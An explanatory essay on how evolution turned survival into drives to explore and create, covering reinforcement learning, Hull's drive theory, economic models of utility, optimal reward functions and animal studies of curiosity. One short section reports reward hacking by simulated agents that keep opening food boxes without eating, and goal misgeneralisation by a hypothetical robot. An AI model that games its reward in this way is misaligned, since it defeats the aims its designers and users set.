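# How evolution turned survival into drives to explore and create, and what this implies for AI reward functions

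## What fitness, reward and drive mean

In evolutionary biology, fitness is an organism's success in surviving and leaving offspring. Natural selection favours inherited traits that raise fitness, and over many generations it has given animals drives, which are built-in tendencies to find certain events or activities rewarding. Hunger and thirst are clearly linked to survival, but the link is harder to see for other drives. Rhesus monkeys, for example, will work for hours at a mechanical puzzle that gives them no food. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues of where such motivation comes from, opens with this finding from 1950.

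How could selection for survival and offspring have produced a drive to explore, when exploring so often brings neither? The question also matters for AI, because many AI systems learn from a numerical reward, often set by a rule that a designer writes by hand. Should these systems instead get their rewards in roughly the way animals did, through a process that tries many rules and keeps the ones under which the learner does well?

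### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from scores for its behaviour, without being given correct answers. The learner, or agent, interacts with its environment in discrete time steps. At each step it observes the state (the situation it is in), takes an action, and then receives a new state and a single number, the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the reward as an immediate measure of how well the agent is performing. The reward function is the rule that produces this number from the state and the action. In many problems it returns zero almost all the time. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over the long run.

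"Over the long run" has an exact meaning. The agent tries to increase its expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one. A value function estimates this sum for each state, while the reward is what the agent receives now. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) gives the example of an early backgammon move that can bring no immediate reward but still have a high value because it prepares a late advance that wins the game.

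Suppose a child with a liking for sweet things has just moved to a new village. Down a lane, past a blue gate, stands a fig tree. Let the taste of a ripe fig give a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method that Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares each forecast with what comes next:

$$\text{error} = \text{reward} + \gamma \times \text{value of next state} - \text{value of current state}$$

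The learner then shifts the value of the current state by some fraction of the error. If the fraction is one half and we ignore $\gamma$, the values change as follows. On the first visit, the child expects nothing under the tree and tastes a fig, so the error is 1 and the tree's value rises to 0.5. The gate's value stays at 0 because the tree had no value yet when the child walked there from the gate. On the second visit, the tree is already worth 0.5 when the child makes that walk, so the gate's value rises to 0.25, even though the child has never eaten there. The fig then raises the tree's value to 0.75. Over many visits, both values approach 1 and the error approaches 0.

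Something similar happens in brains. Dopamine-producing neurons in monkeys respond to an unexpected drop of juice, and after training they respond to the earliest signal that juice is coming. Sutton and Barto regard the parallel as strong but imperfect. For instance, when the juice comes early, the simplest version of the method predicts that the neurons' activity will dip at the usual time, but it doesn't.

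### Two nested searches

The child learned to value the gate and the tree, but natural selection had made sweetness rewarding long before the child was born. People cannot directly sense how nourishing most foods are, and Sutton and Barto argue that evolution made up for this with a reward signal for certain tastes. Someone who had to work out a healthy diet by experiment would have limited time and might eat something poisonous.

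The optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues formalizes this idea by describing selection and learning as two searches, one inside the other. The outer search varies the reward function across generations, and fitness determines which reward functions spread. The inner search runs within one life, where the reward function stays fixed and the individual looks for a good value function and policy. The child's whole life of walking down lanes and tasting things is a single trial in the outer search.

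Evolution and individual learning can pick up different kinds of regularity. Sweet foods have been rich in energy in many places for a very long time, so selection could build a liking for sweetness into the reward function a child inherits. The location of the fig tree holds for only one village and perhaps one lifetime, so the child has to learn it. Barto would expect selection to make a particular location rewarding only if it had provided food for many generations.

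Fitness cannot serve as the reward in the inner search because no animal can observe its own fitness. Selection could, however, attach reward to observable things that had predicted fitness in the past. Internalisation is a convenient name for this process, in which an outer criterion such as survival produces inner rewards that the individual pursues for their own sake. The child eats figs because they taste good, not in order to have descendants.

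### Primary reward, secondary reward and Hull's theory

The taste of the fig is a primary reward, meaning it is rewarding before the individual learns anything. The blue gate has become a secondary reward, pleasant to see because it predicted figs. If the tree dies, the gate will lose its appeal after some disappointing visits, but the liking for sweetness will remain. Psychologists call this gradual loss of appeal extinction.

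For several decades psychologists argued over whether curiosity is rewarding in itself or only because it leads to other rewards, such as food. They disagreed partly because they used the word "drive" in different ways. Robert Woodworth took it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is "the supply of energy that puts it in motion" (quoted in Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). In 1918 he counted exploration as part of our "native equipment". Clark Hull, a Yale psychologist whose theory became far more influential, tied the word to bodily need.

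Hull held that all motivation comes either from needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from things that an individual has learned to associate with them. *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, his 1949 paper, states the core of this theory in one postulate, in which relief from a need is the reward. When a response occurs close to a stimulus, and the nerve signals characteristic of a need then diminish, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke that response again. Under one corollary, a neutral signal that regularly accompanies such relief can come to reinforce behaviour by itself. Under another, neutral signals that accompany a drive can become the source of a secondary drive.

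Hull's theory was unusually specific. He described the hunger drive as rising roughly linearly for the first three hours without food, peaking at about 59 hours, and fading by about 100 as the animal weakens. He calculated the tendency to perform a learned act by multiplying drive by the strength of the habit and by terms for the size of the incentive, its delay and the intensity of the stimulus. Because these terms are multiplied, a habit produces no behaviour when drive is zero. Hull also allowed one drive to partly energise habits learned under another, which made the theory somewhat more flexible.

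A follower of Hull could still explain the monkey and its puzzle by saying that handling objects has led to food before, so handling has become a secondary reward, like the gate. If so, the liking should take time to form, since the animal needs many pairings of handling with food, and it should fade when the pairings stop. Barto reports evidence against both predictions. Children explore very soon after birth, with little opportunity for the necessary pairings, and the chance to explore still motivates without any new pairing with a primary reward.

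Exploration was one of several difficulties for Hull's theory. Animals also eagerly eat foods that meet no apparent need, prefer some foods to others when they are not hungry, and work for electrical stimulation of the brain even when they lack nothing. These findings don't challenge Hull's view that hunger and thirst are primary drives, but they contradict the claim that there are no others.

Some psychologists responded by adding curiosity to the list of primary drives. Robert White objected in 1959 that this would change the concept beyond recognition, because exploring repairs no deficit in the body, has no natural end point like a full stomach, and leads an animal to seek out the novelty that arouses it. His objection holds for Hull's definition of a drive, but not for the wider one, which includes any built-in tendency to find a kind of event or activity rewarding.

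### Where reward signals arise

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when it depends on some separate result, such as food or a prize, and intrinsic when the activity is its own reward. The distinction does not depend on whether the reward comes from outside or inside the body. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning can mislead readers on this point because it shows the reward arriving from the environment.

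Barto identifies the agent in that diagram with only the part of the animal that learns from reward. Everything else is environment, including the rest of the body and the brain systems that compute the reward signal. A fig contains sugar but no reward. The child's nervous system produces the reward signal by combining the taste of the sugar with the current level of hunger, so the signal will be weaker if the child has just had lunch. Praise works through the brain in the same way. Some reward signals, such as those from recalling a pleasant memory, may need no outside event.

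So every reward signal an animal has arises inside it, whether it comes from a meal or a puzzle. Both kinds also depend on the outside world. Food is rewarding only in combination with an internal state, and the monkey's interest in the puzzle depends on there being a puzzle. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp computational feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and that they differ only in degree. Eating has a short and fairly reliable causal connection to fitness, while the connection between play and fitness is long and uncertain. In this usage, intrinsic reward is reward for activities such as exploring and playing, rather than for meeting a need or completing a task, and some cases fall in between.

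Barto argues that an animal's surroundings change, but much of its internal machinery passes from one generation to the next almost unaltered. This machinery includes the capacity to store memories and compare them with what the animal perceives. Novelty and surprise depend on this comparison, so selection could plausibly have tied reward to them.

The theory simplifies reward to a single number, which stands for the combined effect of many brain systems. Sutton and Barto think it unlikely that any brain contains a single master reward signal.

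### When reward and aim come apart

An artificial agent gets its reward function from its designers rather than from evolution. According to Sutton and Barto, designers commonly choose a reward by informal trial and error, watching what the agent learns and adjusting the reward if the result is wrong. The result can go wrong in at least two ways.

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer did not want. Singh and colleagues saw a small case of it in simulation. Some of the reward functions they tried led agents to keep opening food boxes without stopping to eat, although only eating counted towards fitness.

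Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI system learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. For example, if a robot is rewarded for reaching its charger and trains only in rooms where the charger is by a window, it may learn to head for windows and keep doing so after someone moves the charger.

In the boxes example, the reward function rewarded the wrong thing. The robot's reward function may be faultless; the problem is that its training rooms did not separate chargers from windows.

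Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation are harder to tell apart when one search is nested inside another. Sutton and Barto note that evolved tastes can be harmful in environments unlike the ancestral ones. A child in a sweet shop, for example, can get a lot of reward with little nourishment. If selection is compared to the designer, this resembles reward hacking, because the reward function rewards sweetness and the shop supplies it. If selection is compared to the training process, and the love of sweetness to the goal that training produced, it looks like goal misgeneralisation. Anyone who argues from evolution to AI needs to say which comparison they intend, because reward hacking calls for a better reward function and goal misgeneralisation for more varied training.

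### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can answer both of the opening questions. Formal theory can show under what conditions selection would favour a reward for exploring, but not that any real ancestor met those conditions. Animal studies can show that a drive is built in, but they examine animals that selection has already shaped. In simulations, researchers can watch reward functions evolve from the start, but the simulated worlds are so simple that the results may not transfer. Creativity is a harder case than exploration because researchers dispute its evolutionary origin. Experiments with artificial agents test whether rewards for exploration help machines learn, and whether an automatic search can find better reward functions than people write. Studies of language models show the lasting effects of training on reward in systems already in wide use. Experiments can inform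 the decision about whether anyone should build drives into AI, but they can't settle it, because it depends partly on which risks are worth taking.

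## The theory of why selection would reward more than survival

Economists have studied this problem for food, a simpler want than curiosity. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people want food, and much else, for its own sake. They note that Jeremy Bentham listed 26 kinds of simple pleasure and pain. If selection favours offspring, and people can reason about how to get what they want, then people could want only offspring and treat food as a means to that end. Yet people even give up offspring for other things they want, as in the demographic transition, when fertility fell as incomes rose.

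Their answer concerns the utility function, the economists' counterpart of a reward function. It gives each outcome a score, and the individual chooses the action with the highest expected score.

### Ancestral and local information

In Rayo and Robson's model, an individual takes a single action, $x$, such as eating a certain amount of some food. Its fitness depends on $x$ and on a state of the world, $\sigma$, that nobody observes directly. Two signals carry partial information about $\sigma$. The ancestral signal, $s$, represents what has held true over evolutionary time, for instance that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The local signal, $t$, represents what the individual learns during its life, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks.

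In the model, selection (called "Nature") first fixes a utility function that suits $s$. Next, the individual observes $t$ and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Then $\sigma$ takes its value and determines fitness. The best action is the one with the highest expected fitness given both signals.

Rayo and Robson reject the idea that humans know both $s$ and $t$. If an individual did know both, its utility function could be fitness itself, and it would work out the best action on its own. But no baby knows that the fit between its immune system and a future mate's will matter to their children, yet adults seem to like the smell of compatible mates.

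At the other extreme, the utility function could assign 1 to the best action for each possible $t$ and 0 to every other action. The individual would then be an automaton following a huge inherited list of instructions. Rayo and Robson think an animal that draws its own inferences would be more efficient. They choose the case in between, where the individual does not know $s$ and the utility function cannot vary with $t$.

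Wanting only fitness fails in this case. An individual with that utility function acts on $t$ alone, so it does the same thing whatever $s$ happens to be, while the best action rises with $s$. For a given $t$, the two can agree for at most one value of $s$. Rayo and Robson's main theorem is that a fairly simple addition solves the problem:

$$\text{utility} = \text{fitness} + \alpha(x, s)$$

The extra term, $\alpha$, depends on the action and the ancestral signal but not on anything local. An individual can therefore inherit $\alpha$, keep it for life, and choose the best action for every $t$ without learning $s$. The theorem requires that higher signals point to a higher $\sigma$, that a higher $\sigma$ makes more of the action worthwhile, and that the returns to the action diminish. If there are several actions, doing more of one must not make another less worthwhile.

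### An example with numbers

The following example applies Rayo and Robson's theorem but is not theirs. Let $x$ be how much more of some fruit an animal eats than usual, negative if it eats less. Fitness is $\sigma x - x^2/2$, where $\sigma$ is the benefit per unit of the fruit and $x^2/2$ is the fitness lost by departing from the usual diet. Before any evidence, $\sigma$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each signal equals $\sigma$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1.

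The best estimate of $\sigma$ is $(s+t)/3$ for someone who knows both signals and $t/2$ for someone who knows only $t$. Expected fitness is highest when $x$ equals the estimate, so the best action is $(s+t)/3$. Suppose the fruit has been very good for the animal's ancestors, with $s = 6$. The theorem then gives an extra term of $3x - x^2/4$.

| Local signal | Best action | Choice of an animal that wants only fitness | Choice with the extra term |
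|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 2 | 0 (expected fitness 0) | 2 (expected fitness 2) |
| $t = 3$ | 3 | 1.5 (expected fitness 3.375) | 3 (expected fitness 4.5) |

Any amount $x$ is the best amount when the local signal is $t = 3x - 6$. An animal with that signal estimates $\sigma$ at $(3x-6)/2$, so it expects eating a little more fruit to change its fitness at a rate of $(3x-6)/2 - x$, or $x/2 - 3$. For the animal to stop at exactly $x$, the extra term has to cancel this rate, so its slope must be $3 - x/2$. A term with that slope is $3x - x^2/4$.

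The $3x$ term makes the animal eat more. The $-x^2/4$ term makes it respond less to its own evidence, $t$. This is correct because an animal that knew $s$ would have less to learn from $t$. A simple liking worth $2x$, without the second term, would also give the right choice at $t = 0$, but at $t = 3$ the animal would choose 3.5 instead of 3.

Averaged over all possible signals, an animal that wants only fitness has an expected fitness of 1/4. So does an animal with an instinct to eat $s/2$ whatever it sees. An animal that combines the inherited term with local knowledge has an expected fitness of 1/3.

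An animal can have a utility function that contains its own fitness, even though it can't observe that fitness, because the whole sum can also be written as $(\sigma + 3)x - \tfrac{3}{4}x^2$, which refers only to the fruit and how good it is. Rayo and Robson make the same point about their general formula. The animal needs some idea of how good the fruit is, but it doesn't need to have any idea of offspring.

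### Why the strength of a drive need not match its importance

In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) argue that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of the outcome's significance. They call it inaccurate to think that people want things in proportion to what those things add to fitness. In one simple case, the earlier draft gives the inherited term a weight of $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the ancestral signal's share of the total precision. This weight falls toward zero as the individual's own information improves relative to the ancestral information, and grows without limit as it worsens.

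They illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross, but hikers worry more about polar bears. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so a fixed fear has little downside. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave more of that decision to their judgement.

The theorem also applies to actions other than eating, so $x$ could be time spent exploring. An animal can seldom tell in advance what it will find in an unfamiliar place or what use the knowledge will have. The theory implies that the animal will have a strong built-in liking for exploring if exploring usually benefited its ancestors, and a built-in aversion if it usually harmed them. So the model explains how selection could favour a drive to explore, but it doesn't predict that any particular species will have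 one.

The model makes some predictions about learning from others. When ancestral information is precise, an animal should depart from it only on strong local evidence, so its companions should take its behaviour seriously. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on monkeys that had no inborn fear of snakes. The monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey act afraid of one, but they were much harder to teach to fear flowers in the same way. The match is suggestive, though Rayo and Robson knew of these results when they built the model.

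### Too few offspring to learn from

The individual in Rayo and Robson's model reasons perfectly from what it knows. Robson's earlier paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), studies one that learns by trial and error, choosing repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds. If its utility for each level of consumption matches the rate at which that level produces offspring, a simple rule of thumb lets it adapt to any odds and do as well as evolution could make it do, without any beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves that, conversely, any rule that succeeds for all odds must behave as if it used this utility function.

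The companion survey, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), argues that an individual cannot learn which gambles are best just by counting the offspring each one brings, because one life contains too few offspring. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. Suppose an individual tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. It will commit to B, the worse option, one time in three.

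An individual with a built-in preference for A never makes this mistake. It averages 5/3 offspring, while one that experiments averages 14/9 after committing, or about 7% fewer per generation. Even if the trials themselves did not reduce the number of offspring, the lineage that experiments would be only about half as large as the other after ten generations.

Robson compares utility to the scores in a chess program. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not calculate to the end of the game, so it gave points for pieces and positions. Designers could estimate these points from thousands of complete games, much as selection draws on the lives of many ancestors. When checkmate is too many moves away to calculate, a program that gives points for rooks will win more often than one that gives points only for checkmate.

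Utilities also reduce the number of instructions an animal needs. With a rule for each pair, an animal that might have to choose between any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 rules. If it can compare utilities, it needs only one per food, or 100 in total.

This argument extends to exploration more easily than the argument from ancestral information does. It applies whenever success is rare and delayed, as the benefits of knowing a territory often are.

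### Drives that compensate for mistakes

In the models so far, the right utility function always leads to the best choice. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an individual that sometimes chooses wrongly even with the right utility function, because it misjudges its evidence. The individual must accept or refuse an option, such as a meal, and each choice carries some probability of surviving to reproduce. It receives a noisy signal of each probability, but it has to interpret both signals by the same rule, even if one is much more reliable than the other. Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1, and selection can attach a further utility, $y$, to accepting.

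If the individual judged its chances correctly, the best $y$ would be zero, and wanting only descendants would be ideal. If it misjudges them, $y$ should correct the error it makes in close decisions, which may differ from its average error. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose that the true advantage of accepting is always 0.1 plus half of the perceived advantage. An individual that typically perceives an advantage of 0.6, when the true advantage is 0.4, overrates the option on average. But when it perceives a disadvantage of 0.1, accepting is better by 0.05, and it wrongly refuses. Accepting is better whenever the perceived disadvantage is less than 0.2, so the best $y$ is 0.2, even though this pushes the individual further towards an option it usually overrates.

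Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it would be far harder for selection to correct an individual's beliefs than to adjust its tastes. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and the animals with the better diet will leave more offspring, however complicated the chemistry is. To build in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body, trial and error would have to search through vastly more possibilities.

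A single utility often has to guide choices in several situations where the individual makes different mistakes, and the resulting behaviour can look irrational. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of steak. Hunting conditions change quickly, so a hunter's judgement that today's hunt is too dangerous deserves some trust. His judgement that food is plentiful enough to leave the steak on the table deserves less, because famines are rare and one person learns little about them from experience. A strong liking for steak would send people on reckless hunts, but a weak one would let them leave food uneaten. A moderate liking works better than either if people also feel some discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten, which they experience as temptation. On this account, temptation improves fitness even though people go out of their way to avoid it. Extra impatience for immediate pleasures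 can have a similar effect, since it gives more weight to the pleasure of eating than to its later consequences.

The same paper explains why snakes frighten people more than mushrooms do. Suppose each walk through a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier each time, but most people who eat it fall ill, survive and learn to avoid it. People who cross the swamp get no warning, and after 1,000 crossings only about 37% would still be alive. Selection should therefore favor inborn fear of dangers that people would learn about too late, and leave more to experience when mistakes are survivable.

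### The optimal reward equation

The two nested searches of Singh and colleagues carry the same approach over to reinforcement learning. The outer search looks for the optimal reward function, $r^*$, which they define as follows:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E \rangle} \, [F(h)]$$

Here $A(r)$ is a particular learner $A$ with reward function $r$. The learner spends its whole life in an environment $E$, drawn from the distribution $P$ of environments in which it might live. $h$ is the history of everything that happens in that life, and $F(h)$ is the life's fitness. A reward function's score is the average fitness over many such lives, each in a newly drawn environment. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest score in $R$, the set of reward functions the learner can use.

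Singh and colleagues point out that the learner's average fitness with this reward function can never be lower than with fitness-based reward, which might, for example, be 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. This is because the set $R$ has to include fitness-based reward, and the highest score in a set is at least as high as any other. If no other reward function in $R$ scores higher, fitness-based reward is itself optimal.

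This guarantee follows from the definition, so it is weaker than it may sound. The optimal reward function may be only slightly better, or no better at all. The guarantee concerns an average, so some individuals may do worse. It covers only environments drawn from $P$, not new ones such as the sweet shop. It also assumes that the search finds the best reward function, which neither selection nor a computer reliably does.

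In the equation, the optimal reward function depends on the learner as well as the environment. If we change how $A$ learns, remembers or plans, a different reward function may be optimal.

### What happens when the learner has fewer limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that another reward function can strictly beat the fitness-based one when the agent has limits, such as a short planning horizon or a poor model of its surroundings. They discuss a designer's objective rather than fitness, but the structure is the same.

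In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see the worm, but it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it gets reward only for eating and the worm is farther away than it can plan, every move looks equally good and it wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues searched for a better mix of two rewards, one for eating and one for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same situation.

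The added reward made a large difference at intermediate planning depths. At some of these depths, a bird with the best mix did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further but got reward only for eating. With no planning, both birds moved at random and the added reward made no difference. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could always plan a route to the worm, and no inner reward could improve on the designer's objective.

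Another bird had a faulty map that did not distinguish between two squares inside a dark room. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, apparently expecting to come out on the other. The best reward function penalised it for being in places where its predictions were often wrong, so it took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms. Its result was within 1% of the best that Sorg and colleagues could get from any bird that avoided the room. The useful addition here was mainly an aversion, though the best mix also included a small reward for actions the bird had seldom tried.

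Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from inner rewards, and that the gains shrink as the range of agents available to the designer grows. If so, the case for giving AI systems animal-like drives should weaken as they become more capable, though the theory only partly supports this conclusion.

First, better reasoning cannot make up for missing information. The animal in the fruit example calculates perfectly, but if it wants only fitness, it still chooses 0 when it should choose 2, because it does not know $s$.

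Suppose instead that the animal learns $s$, perhaps because someone tells it how good the fruit has been for its ancestors. Fitness alone would now be the ideal utility function. If the animal still has its inherited liking for the fruit, it counts the ancestral evidence twice, once in its beliefs and once in its tastes. At $t = 0$ it eats 3.33 instead of 2, and its expected fitness falls from 2 to 1.11. So a drive that helps an ignorant learner can harm a well-informed one. A designer who copied drives from animals into a system that had read most of what humans know about the world could run into this problem.

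An agent without limits would still explore, but only when it expected to gain more from the information than it lost by exploring. It would explore as a strategy, without needing a separate reward for it. Sorg and colleagues cite a related 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that a limited agent with a reward for rarely tried actions can catch up with an ideal reasoner in a reasonable time. In that setting, a reward for novelty substitutes for calculating what information is worth and takes less computation.

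Whether a learner counts as limited also depends on its environment. Planning eight steps ahead is enough on a grid of nine squares, but no practical amount of planning covers every consequence of running a business. The gains in the worm experiment were largest at intermediate depths, so making a very weak learner somewhat better could increase the value of inner rewards. The conjecture does not specify how able a learner must be before the gains become negligible, and its support comes from very small simulated worlds.

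### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often want to help a learner without changing its aim. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add reward with this property. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, usually higher for states closer to the goal, and adds the following bonus to the reward at each step:

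$$\text{bonus} = \gamma \times \text{potential of next state} - \text{potential of current state}$$

For the child in the previous section who is learning the way to a fig tree, suppose the potential is 0 in the village, 0.5 at the blue gate and 1 under the tree, ignoring $\gamma$. The child gets a bonus of 0.5 for walking to the gate and another 0.5 for going on to the tree, but loses 0.5 for going back from the gate to the village. Any walk that ends where it began earns a total bonus of zero. If the child instead got 0.5 for each arrival at the gate and lost nothing for leaving, it could earn more by walking back and forth between the village and the gate all day than by eating figs.

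The general proof uses the same cancellation. When we add up the discounted bonuses over an endless future, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, except the starting state's, so the total is minus the starting state's potential, whatever the learner does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this work to all changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

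The drives discussed so far differ from potential-based bonuses because they change which behaviour gets the most reward. The inherited term in the fruit example moves the animal's preferred amount from 0 to 2, and it would be useless if it didn't. Potential-based bonuses also lose their influence over time. Singh and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora that these bonuses are equivalent to giving the learner different initial value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Curiosity and play last longer. In the boxes experiment, one group of agents had to keep handling boxes through a long period without food for the habit to be useful later.

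Preserving the best policy also does little for a learner that will never find it, such as the bird with the faulty map. Potential-based bonuses are therefore the more cautious choice for a designer. They can speed up learning without adding a new aim, but they can't permanently make up for a learner's limits as a drive can.

### Reward for restoring the body's balance

None of these theories specifies how an animal's body might calculate reward from one moment to the next. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for bodily needs that revives Hull's idea of reward as relief. They describe the state of the body by a list of quantities $h_i$, such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal value $h_i^*$. Like Hull, they use "drive" for the pressure of unmet needs, which they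 measure as a distance from the ideal:

$$D = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

Homeostatic reward is the fall in $D$ from one step to the next. The constants $n$ and $m$ control how sharply $D$ rises as a need moves away from its ideal. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, a single need that is 5 units from its ideal gives $D = 25$. A mouthful that reduces the gap to 4 lowers $D$ to 16, for a reward of 9. The same mouthful gives a reward of only 3 when the gap is 2 units, and if the animal is already at its ideal, eating more gives a negative reward. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier animal, which matches experimental findings.

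Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal state, provided that it discounts future rewards. The proof is short if time passes in steps. Write $D_k$ for the pressure at step $k$ and add up the discounted rewards:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (D_k - D_{k+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k D_{k+1}$$

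The starting pressure, $D_0$, is fixed, so the total on the left can increase only by reducing the sum on the right, which is the discounted total of all future departures from the ideal.

If $\gamma$ equals 1, the factor $(1-\gamma)$ is zero and the equivalence fails. The rewards then cancel like potential-based bonuses, leaving only the difference in pressure between the first and last states. An animal that starts at a pressure of 4, climbs to 10 and then returns to 0 collects the same total reward as one that goes straight to 0, although the detour might kill it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that this is why animals discount the future at all.

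The theory also covers behaviour that begins before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated learner with homeostatic reward learned the same response.

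However, this theory explains at most one family of drives. The proof equates reward with bodily stability, which is not the same as fitness. An animal could keep a perfect temperature and glucose level all its life and leave no offspring. Like Hull's theory, homeostatic reward also leaves out exploration, because the formula gives a monkey no reward for solving a puzzle when there is no food to gain.

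### What the models assume

Rayo and Robson assume that selection chooses the best possible utility function. They say they do not model the evolutionary process, and they intend this choice as a metaphor for the long-run result of trial and error among inherited utility functions. The optimal reward equation likewise defines the best reward function without specifying how it would be found. Real selection works with whatever mutations arise, and it can stop at a utility function that is better than similar ones but not the best possible.

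Samuelson and Swinkels address this more directly by assuming that accepting an option becomes no worse, on average, as it looks better to the individual. Fitness then has a single peak as $y$ varies, so small changes in liking can lead to the best value step by step. The process is therefore plausible for one taste in one kind of situation, but in richer settings fitness may have more than one peak.

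The models also do not settle why selection would have used drives rather than some other means. In Rayo and Robson's model, an individual that knew $s$, or an automaton with a complete list of instructions, would act just as well. Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic but allow that the arrangement humans ended up with may be a historical accident. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore several relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that taking these ideas seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

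A more basic difficulty is that these models can explain almost any drive after the fact. We can suppose that the ancestral signal was high for whatever an animal likes and low for whatever it dislikes. Robson himself warns against "just-so" stories, explanations made to fit a single phenomenon, and asks for models general enough to avoid them. To apply the theory to the monkey and its puzzle, we would need an independent estimate of how often handling strange objects benefited the monkey's ancestors, and none of the models provides one.

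## Animal studies of exploration and play

The models in the previous section explain how selection could have built a drive to explore, but a follower of Hull would still attribute exploration to habits that food once rewarded. Psychologists have tested this explanation since the middle of the twentieth century, and the results have generally not supported it. Whether exploring and playing helped animals survive is a separate question that takes years of watching wild animals to answer, and the field studies disagree.

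### What animals will work for

The basic method is to reward an animal for a task with only the chance to explore. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article on the early experiments, describes rats that crossed an electrified grid to reach an area with many compartments. Other rats learned to distinguish two levels of brightness when the only reward for each correct choice was 60 seconds in a maze. Singh and colleagues add that under certain conditions even hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat.

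Monkeys will work for the chance to handle an object. In one follow-up to the puzzle experiments that the psychologist Harry Harlow reported in 1950, monkeys faced a board with pairs of screw eyes, each with one red and one green. Only the red ones came out, and a monkey that pulled one out could keep it for several seconds. Within a few sessions, the monkeys reached for the red ones and mostly ignored the green.

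Monkeys will also work for something to look at or hear. They held open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, to watch what was happening outside. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook illustration based on a 1954 experiment, a toy train was a stronger incentive to look through such a door than a bowl of fruit. This is hard to explain with Hull's theory, since a monkey should have learned to associate the sight of fruit with eating. Monkeys in a soundproofed room pressed a lever that played 12 seconds of noise from their colony, and when the experimenters swapped the levers, the monkeys switched too.

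### Why learned habit is a poor explanation

Barto argues that exploration is not a learned habit because it starts too early and does not fade. Both arguments also apply to monkeys and rats. Infant rhesus monkeys start handling objects within days of birth, and by two or three months they can learn simple problems for the chance to handle something. A follower of Hull might still argue that a few days are enough to learn the habit, because an infant that grasps at its mother gets milk.

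A rat does lose interest in any particular object, touching and sniffing it much less after the first few minutes. But if the experimenter puts a different object in the cage, the rat immediately starts investigating again. This would be strange if exploring were a habit that food had once reinforced, because exploring without finding food should weaken the whole habit, and a new object would not restore it.

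Experiments with light are harder to explain by secondary reward. Animals in a dark cage will press a lever that briefly turns on a light. Animals raised without any visual experience for their first several months pressed such a lever at an extraordinarily high rate. Light could not have become a secondary reward for them by being paired with food, because they had never seen anything before.

### Curiosity or a need for stimulation

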